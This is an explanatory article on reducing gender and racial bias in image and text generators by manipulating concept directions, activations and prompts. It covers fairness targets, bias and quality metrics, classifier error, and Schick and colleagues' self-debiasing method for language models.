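# Reducing bias in generative models by changing how they represent concepts

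## What it means to change a concept inside a generative model

Generative models produce new text or images from a written prompt. A large language model continues the prompt, and a text-to-image generator makes a picture to match it. Both learn from huge collections of material, much of it scraped from the internet, and both have to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" does not specify sex, age or skin colour, but a photograph has to show a particular person, and image generators tend to fill in these details similarly from one picture to the next. Concept manipulation is a family of methods for reducing this skew by changing how the model represents a concept. A concept here is a property that people can name, such as "doctor", "female" or "threatening", and that the model encodes in its internal numbers.

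Several studies have found that image generators depict doctors mostly as men. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, generated more than 1,000 images from the prompt "a doctor" with Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open generator, and an automatic classifier labelled 90.7% of them male. For "a nurse", it labelled 94.6% female. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, report a bias score for "doctor" in the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 that corresponds to about 96% men. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared AI pictures of specialty doctors with staffing data from England's National Health Service and found that men made up 82% of the doctors pictured but 47% of the workforce.

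Some models favour women instead of men. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) tested six open image models on hospital jobs. Five drew surgeons mostly or always as men, while FLUX.1-dev drew 77% of them as women. All six drew every nurse as a woman. Among commercial systems, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found that more than 96% of the people drawn by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 were white, but that under neutral prompts Gemini favoured women and GPT favoured men. A correction that simply adds women would therefore help one model and make another worse. Newer versions of a model don't reliably reduce the skew either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) found 77%, 77%, 81% and then 70% men across four generations of Stable Diffusion, using the same 20 occupations.

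### Two things called bias

Counting doctors across many outputs for the same prompt shows whether one group appears far more often than another. Each image can still be acceptable on its own, since a male doctor is a valid result for "a photo of a doctor". The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls this imbalance representation bias and distinguishes it from stereotyping bias, where the output ties a group to roles, settings, clothes or postures that the prompt didn't mention.

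Image generators can stereotype people even when the prompt specifies their gender. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for a photograph of a man working in some occupation and then for a woman in the same one. Each pair started from identical random noise, so only the gender word differed. The men examined a dog or worked at a machine, while the women smiled or posed for the camera. This difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger for jobs that employ few women. A generator could therefore draw equal numbers of male and female doctors but show the men treating patients and the women posing, and counting the men and women would not reveal the bias.

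*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists another form of unequal treatment, a tendency to produce higher-quality images for one gender. It also cautions that "gender" in this literature means how a figure in an image looks to an observer, not anyone's identity, and this applies to all these numbers. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests separately for images that contradict the prompt, such as a woman where the user asked for a man. A method that balances the genders across images by strongly altering how the model represents gender could easily cause that error.

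Text models have the same two problems. If a model nearly always continues a story about a doctor with "he", the mix of its stories is skewed, although each story is harmless. A continuation that insults an ethnic group is biased on its own, however rarely the model produces it.

### How a prompt becomes text or a picture

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from the tokens around it. After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(w | w₁, …, wₖ) for a token w that follows the tokens w₁ to wₖ. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

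Activations are the numbers that the layers compute as they process an input. They change with each input, while the weights, which the model learned in training, stay fixed. If "his" has probability 0.8 and "her" 0.1 after "The doctor picked up", something in the activations at that point favours "his" because of the weights.

Most image generators in this literature are diffusion models, and Stable Diffusion is the standard test case. Its text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. In early versions, this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and it has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023, *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*). The picture starts as random noise. At each step a second network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts some of it. After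 perhaps 50 steps a clean picture remains. To save computation, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and expands it at the end.

The denoiser takes in the encoded prompt through its cross-attention layers. For each region of the unfinished image, these layers compute how relevant each token is and mix in information from the tokens according to that relevance, so "doctor" can shape a face, a coat and a stethoscope in different places. At each step, the program usually also runs the denoiser without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two results, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the first few steps fix the layout and often the gender. When they switched the gender word after those steps, as few as half the images showed the gender they had asked for.

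In the early Stable Diffusion models, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The activations at its narrowest point are called h-space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, h-space is a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. It is useful because changing it often has a recognisable visual effect, such as adding a smile to a face. Newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use transformers as denoisers. Transformers have no such narrow point, so methods built for h-space do not work on them without modification.

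### Concepts as directions

The usual way to find a concept such as "male" in a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers comes from word embeddings, tables that assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", which suggests that the difference represents gender. Subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives a roughly similar vector, and "doctor" lies closer to "man" than to "woman".

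A difference of this kind is a concept direction, a vector along which one concept grows stronger or weaker. Projecting a word's vector onto the direction measures how strongly the word carries the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this to remove the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". They left it in words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "father", and tried to keep useful associations unrelated to gender. Most later work has the same aim but uses far larger models.

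Bolukbasi and colleagues also distinguished direct bias, the association between a neutral word and "he" or "she", from indirect bias, which appears between neutral words. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", plausibly because both have female associations. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that much of this indirect bias remains after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". To measure the effect, they took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, 500 male-biased and 500 female-biased, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after it, where chance would give about 50%.

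This result shows that a zero on the chosen direction is weak evidence that the bias is gone, because the procedure guarantees a zero there. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* draws a similar lesson for models that link images and text, where bias spreads over several directions at once. The first result is about static word vectors, so it does not prove that removing a direction fails to remove bias inside a modern generator.

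Concepts also overlap. Chefer and colleagues broke down Stable Diffusion's concepts into weighted mixtures of vocabulary words, and found that "nerdy" has a large weight in "professor". Varying that weight changed the professor's baldness, glasses and suit, and the library in the background. Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sorted the h-space activations behind 2,000 generated faces into two clusters, which did not match male and female. They conclude that the space is highly entangled. I read this as showing only that gender is not the most prominent difference between faces, not that it has no direction in h-space. Li and colleagues learned usable "male" and "female" vectors there by specifying which concept to search for.

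### Adding, removing and setting a concept

Later methods mostly use a direction in three operations. As an example, an activation might have just two numbers, a = (3, 1), and a direction d = (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, might stand for "male". The projection of a onto d is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is how much "male" the activation contains. A second activation, b = (0, −1), has a projection of −0.8.

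| Operation | Formula | Result for a | Result for b | Projections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction, strength 2 | a + 2d | (4.2, 2.6) | (1.2, 0.6) | 4.6 and 1.2 |
| Project it out | a − (a·d)d | (1.44, −1.08) | (0.48, −0.36) | 0 and 0 |
| Set it to 1 | a − (a·d)d + 1d | (2.04, −0.28) | (1.08, 0.44) | 1 and 1 |

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, so the gap of 3.4 between a and b stays the same, and an activation that was already strongly male becomes more so. A negative strength pushes the other way. The strength has to be chosen by trial and error, because too little leaves the stereotype in place and too much can make the output depart from the prompt.

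Projecting out d removes any difference between a and b along d by setting both projections to zero, but zero may not be neutral. If activations for men average 3 along this direction and those for women average 1, the midpoint is 2, so zero falls below even the women's average. Setting the projection to the midpoint instead avoids this problem, but requires measuring the midpoint first.

The same arithmetic shows where side effects come from. Suppose a second concept, "old", has the direction (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with d. Projecting out "male" then also reduces the amount of "old" in a from 3 units to 1.44, making the doctor younger unintentionally. The loss is the amount of "male" removed times the cosine, 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56, and would be zero only if the two directions were at right angles. In images, this unwanted change is called attribute entanglement.

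None of the three operations produces an even mix by itself, because each acts on one output at a time. For example, making every picture of a doctor look halfway between male and female does not produce a set with equal numbers of men and women. Li and colleagues therefore add either the "male" or the "female" vector to each image, choosing at random with equal probability.

### Four places to intervene

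A concept passes through several stages between prompt and output, and one can change it at any of them. The choice usually depends on which stages one can access.

| Place | What changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words, for example "a female doctor" | Permission to send text; a website is enough |
| Prompt encoding | The vectors that stand for the words | A way to feed in one's own vectors, in practice a local copy of the model |
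| Activations | The numbers inside the layers during a run | A local copy, and code that can overwrite a layer's output |
| Weights | The stored numbers that govern every run | A local copy, and control over the version that people use |

Changing activations while the model runs is called steering. Its effect ends with the run, so an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next. An edit to the weights applies to every later prompt, including those it was not intended for.

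Outsiders can influence closed models only through the prompt, and they don't fully control even that. Vandewiele and colleagues point out that services such as DALL-E 3 add hidden text to the user's prompt and may change that text without notice. For this reason they used only models with downloadable weights, as do most researchers who work on internal representations. Some methods don't fit into a single row of the table. For example, a language-model method may change only the prompt but still need the full list of next-word probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

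### Two meanings of "self-debiasing"

The term "self-debiasing" causes confusion because text and image researchers use it for different things. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, introduced it to describe a language model that uses only its internal knowledge to make biased text less probable. The user supplies a short description of the unwanted behaviour, which can be a single word such as "sexist", and the method compares next-word probabilities with and without that description. It needs no training data and does not change the model's weights.

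Korada and colleagues' SelfDebias adjusts an image generator's h-space activations without anyone describing the bias in words. It groups the model's own sample images by similarity, then nudges new images towards a more even spread over the groups. The "Self" in the name is slightly inaccurate because the grouping relies on CLIP's image encoder, a separate network that Stable Diffusion does not use to generate images.

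Neither method requires labelled examples, but they address different kinds of bias. The text method makes a given passage less likely to be sexist or threatening, while the image method evens out the mix across a batch of pictures.

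## Choosing the target and measuring bias and quality

Whether an intervention has helped depends on the target distribution, which is the mix of people that the outputs ought to show. Choosing this mix is a value judgement, so it cannot be settled by measuring the model. *FairGen* (2025) presents a method that can aim for any mix, but leaves the definition of a fair one out of scope because it may depend on the use. Many papers aim for equal shares of each group, and *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* criticises audits that do so without justifying the choice.

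### Even shares, real-world shares or the prompt

Even shares mean half women and half men, or a quarter for each of four racial groups. This target needs no statistics and doesn't copy existing inequality into new pictures. That matters because images can change people's beliefs about how common different groups are, according to user studies that the same survey cites. The target's main weakness is that it depends on the list of groups. Adding a fifth race lowers each original group's share from 25% to 20%, and neither figure comes from a real population.

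Matching real-world shares is accurate, but it requires choosing a country and a year, and it preserves whatever barriers shaped the workforce. For a prompt like "a smiling person", there are no statistics to match. Generators are also far from this target. The survey cites an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. The training data is another possible baseline. In one case, the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training images. Matching the training data would remove this amplification of bias but still produce three men for every woman.

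An even split between groups is the wrong target when the prompt specifies or implies who should appear. "A female doctor" should always produce a woman, and a historical scene may imply who was present. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use a uniform target for prompts that leave appearance open, such as occupations, but consider it unsuitable where the context implies a particular group.

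Nizam and Davis (2026) argue in *Who Defines Fairness?* that users should choose the target and the system should record it. In their system, a language model looks up demographic figures for the prompt, cites its sources and gives a confidence score. For "doctor", one lookup gave 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. If the confidence is too low, the system uses equal shares of six skin tones instead. Declaring the target seems the most defensible approach, since the debiasing technique rarely determines what the target must be. For example, the method in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) picks an attribute at random for each image, and a user can change the odds without retraining.

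Researchers also have to decide which outputs to count together. Onoda and colleagues pooled images from 200 occupations and found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was almost perfectly balanced by gender, with a score of 0.986 out of 1. A generator that drew every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man could score equally well, so it is safer to score each prompt separately and average the results, as Park and colleagues do. Pictures of groups raise a similar problem. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that methods that apply one correction to a whole scene can improve the overall balance while making the people within each picture more alike.

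### The trouble with the categories

Most of these tests use two genders and four or five races. Park and colleagues treat gender as binary because of the limits of existing datasets and evaluation protocols. Onoda and colleagues use White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino, and acknowledge that this leaves out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also drop Latino, because classifiers often confuse it with other categories. A model could get a perfect score without generating images of anyone from an omitted group.

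Fixed categories also miss other rare attributes. In *RAIGen*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched a model's activations for attributes that the model encodes but seldom generates, including physical traits, cultural symbols and styles missing from fairness checklists. They also found that suppressing the majority attribute spreads its share unevenly over the others, so with three or more groups, reducing the largest is not enough to balance them.

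Nizam and Davis raise a more basic objection, that race is a social category which nobody can reliably read from a face, so they measure skin tone instead. Software crops the face, computes an angle from its colour values and converts the angle to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types used in dermatology. However, their prompts often use racial terms taken from labour statistics. These terms don't correspond one to one with skin tones, so Nizam and Davis compute an error score only when the target consists of skin tones.

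### Scoring the mix

Suppose a classifier labels 136 of 160 doctors male, so the observed shares are p₁ = 136/160 = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.15. With K groups, an even target gives each a share of 1/K, here 0.5. More generally, qᵢ is the target share of group i.

| Score | Formula | Value for 136 of 160 | Value for an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation ratio | largest abs(pᵢ − 1/K), divided by (1 − 1/K) | 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70 | 0 |
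| Fairness discrepancy | √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² | √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.495 | 0 |
| Alignment error | Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0.245 | 0 |
| Fairness Score | 1 − Σ abs(pᵢ − 1/K) / (2(1 − 1/K)) | 0.30 | 1 |

Park and colleagues use the deviation ratio, Nizam and Davis use the alignment error, and Onoda and colleagues use the Fairness Score. Korada and colleagues use the fairness discrepancy, as do Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*. The deviation ratio always runs from 0 to 1, but the maximum fairness discrepancy against an even target is √(1 − 1/K) for K groups, which is 0.71 for two groups and 0.87 for four. A fairness discrepancy of 0.5 is therefore worse for gender, with two groups, than for race, with four, because it is closer to the maximum. The fairness discrepancy also depends on the target, and the same 160 images would have a value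 of 0.537 if the target were the 47% share of men among specialty doctors in England's health service.

Mansi and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its final labels, which can give a very different result. If the classifier gave each gender a probability of 0.5 for every face, the averaged discrepancy would be zero, even though no picture clearly showed a man or a woman.

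None of these scores shows which groups are over- or underrepresented. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested a method called DeCoDi on images of nurses, and the share of women fell from 99.5% to 13%. The deviation ratio improved from 0.99 to 0.74, but the skew had reversed toward men. For firefighters, the white share fell from 88.5% to 11.25%, while the combined share of Black and Indian people rose to 88%. The deviation ratio improved from 0.85 to 0.32, even though the share of Asian people stayed below 1%. Papers should therefore report each group's share alongside any score.

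Chance can also make an unbiased generator look biased. A generator equally likely to produce men and women would rarely produce exactly 80 men in 160 images, so its deviation ratio would average about 0.06 rather than zero. Park and colleagues report 0.06 for gender after debiasing, with 160 images per occupation, so their test could hardly have produced a better result. With only 10 images per prompt, the same generator would average about 0.25.

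*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* recommends setting a tolerance in advance, such as five percentage points either side of the target, and finds few studies that do so. A narrower tolerance requires more images. Near an even split, the 95% margin of error is almost eight points with 160 images, and reducing it to five points takes about 385 images.

### How software labels the people

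*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* lists many studies that label people with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP converts the image and each candidate label, such as "a photo of a male", into vectors, and the image gets the label whose vector is most similar to its own. Onoda and colleagues average six to eight phrases for each race to make the labels less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) warns that the model returns a result for whatever classes a developer defines. A picture of an empty corridor would count as male or female unless the researcher adds another option.

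FairFace is a classifier trained on a dataset of real face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. A face detector first crops the face, and images without a detectable face are usually left out of the count. If an intervention ruins some images so badly that no face is detected, leaving them out can make its results look better than they are.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested FairFace and CLIP on 1,832 generated faces whose prompts named the group, for example "a group of three Black women". FairFace identified race correctly in 95.7% of cases and gender in 99.7%, and CLIP's accuracy was almost identical. DeepFace, another common classifier, was correct on race in 87.7% of cases and on gender in 92.7%. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), reported race accuracy of about 93% for FairFace and 85% for CLIP, with Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces often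 labelled Indian.

Classifiers identify race less accurately in real faces than in generated ones. On photographs from FairFace's own validation set, Onoda and colleagues measured an average accuracy across five races of 76.7% for CLIP and 80.5% for FairFace. CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. Accuracy was probably higher on generated faces because the later study used only four races, and a generator told to draw a Black woman tends to make her race obvious. Race may be less obvious in images generated from neutral prompts.

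These errors can change a bias score considerably. Onoda and colleagues scored the racial balance of the same unmodified model at 0.423 with CLIP, 0.494 with FairFace and 0.286 with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Gender labels can disagree too, despite their high accuracy in the tests above. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compared CLIP with DeepFace on 140 people in generated pictures of doctors. DeepFace found 13 women, and the reported precision and recall imply that CLIP found about 33. The deviation ratio is then 0.81 with DeepFace and 0.53 with CLIP. When nearly everyone is a man, the men mislabelled as women can outnumber the actual women even if the error rate is modest.

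Classifier error is too small to explain the largest skews. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) points out that FairFace would have to mistake a large proportion of non-White faces for White ones to produce such a skew. Human labels support this for race. In *EquiSteer* (2026), annotators judged 66–68% of the people generated by two unmodified models to be white, and about 15% after steering. Differences of a few percentage points between two methods are much less reliable.

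Debiasing may also make the people in generated images harder to label. Kupssinskü and colleagues had two people label 1,200 images in random order, without knowing which came from the debiased model. The labellers' agreement on the race of firefighters fell from 96% to 74% after debiasing, possibly because the method blended features of different groups, but their agreement on the age of CEOs rose from 50% to 83%. Onoda and colleagues found that agreement between their three automatic labellers also rose after training, so the effect seems to depend on the method and the attribute.

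A labelling tool that also guides the intervention gives a poor measure of its effect. Onoda and colleagues trained their model to increase CLIP's scores. When they strengthened one training setting, the balance measured with CLIP kept improving, from 0.664 to 0.703, while the balance measured with FairFace fell from 0.773 to 0.759.

### Measuring bias in text

Text benchmarks usually test whether a model prefers a stereotype to an alternative. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as "Women are bad at maths" and "Men are bad at maths". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability. The ideal score is 50%, which a model choosing at random would also get.

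StereoSet guards against this by including an unrelated continuation in each item, alongside a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical one. The language score L is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful continuation above the unrelated one, and the stereotype score S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype. The combined score is L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50. With L = 90 and S = 60, the combined score is 72. A model that guesses at random gets 50.

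Both benchmarks require the model's word probabilities, whereas BBQ needs only the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions come in two versions. In the ambiguous version, a short text might mention a grandmother and her grandson, followed by a question about who had trouble with a phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other version adds the missing information.

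BBQ's bias score is 2 × (stereotypical answers / answers that pick a person) − 1, multiplied by the error rate for ambiguous questions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 ambiguous questions right, and gives 15 stereotypical and 5 anti-stereotypical answers to the rest. Its score is (2 × 15/20 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.10. A model that always answered "unknown" would score zero but fail the clear questions, so evaluations should report accuracy on both versions alongside the bias score.

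Matched decisions are closer to how companies use these models. A tester writes one loan application, changes only the applicant's name or gender, and compares the answers. If the model approves the man with probability 0.62 and the woman with probability 0.55, the gap is 0.07. Gaps that favour men and gaps that favour women can cancel out in the average, so the share of pairs in which the decision flips is worth reporting too.

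### Measuring quality

Each quality measure detects some kinds of damage and is insensitive to others.

| Measure | What it compares | Better | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Overall statistics of two sets of images | Lower | Changes within individual pictures |
| CLIP text score | An image and its prompt | Higher | Distorted details, and some incoherent pictures |
| PSNR | Pixels of two images from the same seed | Higher | Whether a difference matters to a viewer |
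| LPIPS | Visual features of the same two images | Lower | Damage to the person, if the test covers only the background |
| DINO similarity | Overall content of the same two images | Higher | Whether a change was intended |
| Share of incoherent outputs | An image and a list of acceptable descriptions | Lower | Recognisable but malformed subjects |
| Perplexity | A language model's predictions and real text | Lower | Lost facts, or a failure to follow instructions |
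| Human ratings | An image or text and a person's judgement | Higher | Rare failures, because samples are small |

A seed is the number that determines the random starting noise. If the original and modified models share a seed and a prompt, differences between their pictures come from the intervention. Park and colleagues mask out the person and compare the rest of the picture. PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(M²/E), where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the average squared difference, so an increase of 10 means the error is ten times smaller. LPIPS compares features from a neural network, which follow human perception better than pixels do. DINO, another image network, is used to compare whole pictures, including objects attached to the person, such as a stethoscope. If the method was supposed to change the person, a perfect DINO similarity would suggest that it hadn't.

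FID passes both sets of images through an image classifier and summarises the features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Its formula is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The result depends heavily on the reference set. Mansi and colleagues compared generated faces with FFHQ, a collection of real portraits. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 120, and their method reduced it to 98.9 when they corrected gender. Park and colleagues used the original model's own pictures as the reference, with prompts that involve no people, and report 0.23 for their method. These scores aren't comparable, because Mansi's measure how much the faces resemble real portraits, while Park's measures how little the model has changed.

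FID measured against real portraits from FFHQ can also fall without any gain in realism, because the mix of people has moved closer to the mix in FFHQ. Successful debiasing would raise FID measured against the original model's pictures of people, which is a good reason to use prompts without people for that comparison.

A model can have a good FID even if debiasing changes the backgrounds of its pictures. Park and colleagues show pictures for "face of successful man with his house" in which two earlier methods changed the man's race and also gave some racial groups more run-down houses. If the whole set still contains a plausible range of houses, its overall statistics may barely change, and a test on pictures without people cannot reveal the problem. Comparing pictures generated from the same seed can reveal these changes.

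The CLIP text score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, can miss incoherent images. In Mansi and colleagues' tests, a weight-editing method called UCE scored 0.6155, the same as the unmodified model, even though they report that it sharply increased incoherent outputs. They counted an image as incoherent if LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, answered "neither" when asked whether the image showed, for example, a male nurse, a female nurse or neither. This count depends on the accuracy of LLaVA's answers, so a sample of them needs checking by eye.

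For language models, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens in a test text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on the text and on how the model splits words into tokens, so it is best for comparing one model before and after a change.

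### A minimum test before and after

Before changing anything, the tester should write down the target, the tolerance and the groups. A useful set of prompts includes occupations that the model skews in each direction, including some that were not used to tune the method. It also words each prompt in several ways, because phrasing can greatly affect the result. By FairFace's labels, Onoda and colleagues' method raised the racial balance score by 0.28 on the standard wording, but by only 0.12 on "a professional headshot of a [occupation]". Some prompts should also describe a setting, as in "a carpenter in a workshop", so that the tester can check whether the method damages the background.

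Both versions of the model then run with the same prompts, settings and seeds, and every picture stays in the results, including those without a face. Two unrelated classifiers label the people in the pictures, and a person who doesn't know which model made which picture checks a random sample. The report gives the shares for each prompt, the bias score with its margin of error, the similarity of the backgrounds and the share of incoherent pictures.

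Researchers test whether the intervention changes unrelated images by using prompts that don't mention people. Park and colleagues used 14,926 such captions. Onoda and colleagues used 80, and checked that their model hadn't started adding people to the scenes.

Finally, prompts that name the attribute show whether the model still follows instructions. DeCoDi steers pictures of nurses away from a list of words that includes "woman" and "female", which would work against a request for a female nurse. The test should include prompts for both female and male nurses, and measure how often the picture contradicts the prompt. The equivalent test for a language model combines matched inputs, questions whose text states the answer, and ordinary passages unrelated to the bias.

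## Telling a language model which bias to avoid

Schick and colleagues developed self-debiasing for text in 2021, when language models could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Their method therefore describes the bias in a second prompt instead of asking the model to avoid it. It then checks which words the description makes more likely and makes those words less likely in the real output. Later methods for chat models ask the model directly for a less biased answer. They work through an ordinary chat window, but some make the model noticeably worse at questions it could answer before.

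### Whether a model can recognise biased text

The method depends on the model having learned what the description means. To test this, Schick and colleagues showed a model a piece of text, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p(threat | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.04, the result is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. The formula leaves out the other words in the vocabulary, which share the remaining 0.84. Schick and colleagues call this procedure self-diagnosis.

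They tried it on six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each, they took 20,000 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and compared the models' answers with labels from Perspective API, an automatic classifier for online comments. The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, agreed with the classifier 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest model they tested, an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5, agreed 87.3%.

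The classifier also makes mistakes, so these figures only approximate accuracy. For toxicity, GPT2-XL's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's, while an earlier study found a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective and human annotators. Accuracy dropped sharply for almost every model when the researchers left the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" out of the prompt.

A program could generate several texts and use self-diagnosis to discard the biased ones. This wastes computation and fails if nearly all of the model's output is biased. Schick and colleagues wanted to intervene earlier, while the model is still generating text.

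### Penalising the words that a biased prompt favours

At each step, the program runs the model on the text so far and gets the usual next-word probabilities, p(w). It then runs the model on the same text with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front, which gives a second set of probabilities, p_b(w). The difference between them is

Δ(w) = p(w) − p_b(w)

A negative Δ means that the description made the word more likely, and the method treats such a word as biased. It multiplies p(w) by e^(λΔ) for these words, leaves p(w) unchanged for the rest, and then rescales all the values to add up to 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

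Suppose there are only three possible words and λ is 10.

| Word | p | p_b | Δ | Multiplier | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.363 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

The probability of C falls from 0.20 to about 0.03. A and B both become more likely, but A is still 5/3 times as likely as B, because words that the method doesn't penalize always keep their relative probabilities.

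With a large λ, the multiplier can be so small that the computer rounds the word's probability to zero. If that word appears in a test text, perplexity becomes infinite. To prevent this, Schick and colleagues never let the multiplier fall below 0.01. In the example, λ = 50 would give a multiplier of about 0.00005, which this minimum raises to 0.01, so C ends up at about 0.0025. Setting λ to 100 gives the same result for C.

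A higher λ therefore has most of its effect on words with small differences, and many of these are harmless. If a description raises the probability of a harmless word from 0.10 to 0.12, the multiplier is 0.82 at λ = 10, 0.37 at λ = 50 and 0.14 at λ = 100. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method often penalises harmless words. It can also miss harmful ones, because it uses the difference between the probabilities and ignores their ratio. A rare slur that becomes ten times as likely, going from 0.0001 to 0.001, keeps 91% of its original probability even at λ = 100.

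The method can target several biases at once. The program runs one biased prompt for each bias and uses the most negative Δ for each word. If C has a Δ of −0.20 for threats and +0.05 for profanity, the penalty uses −0.20. Each bias adds one run of the model per generated word, so targeting six biases requires seven runs instead of one.

Schick and colleagues explain why they used this indirect method instead of asking the model for unbiased text. Models at the time handled negation poorly, so "The following text does not contain a threat" could have had the wrong effect. People also rarely say that a text is "not racist" unless someone might think it is, so such an introduction makes a sentence about the weather less likely and a sentence about race more likely. It shifts the probability of every word, while the indirect method leaves most probabilities unchanged.

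In either case, the program still evaluates each word using only the text before it, so it may reject a word that the rest of the sentence would have made harmless.

### Less toxic text and higher perplexity

Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL with 1,225 prompts that tend to make language models produce toxic text. They targeted all six attributes at once and had the model generate 20 tokens after each prompt. They then used Perspective API to label the continuations.

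| Setting | Continuations with an undesired attribute, average of six | Reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT2-XL | 39.4% | – | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 28.8% | 27% | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 20.8% | 47% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 17.6% | 55% | 21.4 |

The weakest setting barely raises perplexity. It works about as well as blocking a list of 403 words, which lowered the average to 27.2% but stops the model from using those words even in harmless contexts. Combining the two methods gave 22.2%. Training the model further on 10,000 non-toxic documents was less effective, at 32.8%. Full descriptions also worked better than keywords such as "rude" or "violent". At λ = 100, the keywords gave 22.3% and a perplexity of 19.5, both slightly worse than the full descriptions at λ = 50.

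Schick and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate continuations of 100 of the prompts, with three people rating each continuation. At λ = 100, the average share with an undesired attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. The share rated fluent rose from 83.3% to 87.0%, and the share rated coherent rose from 86.3% to 91.0%.

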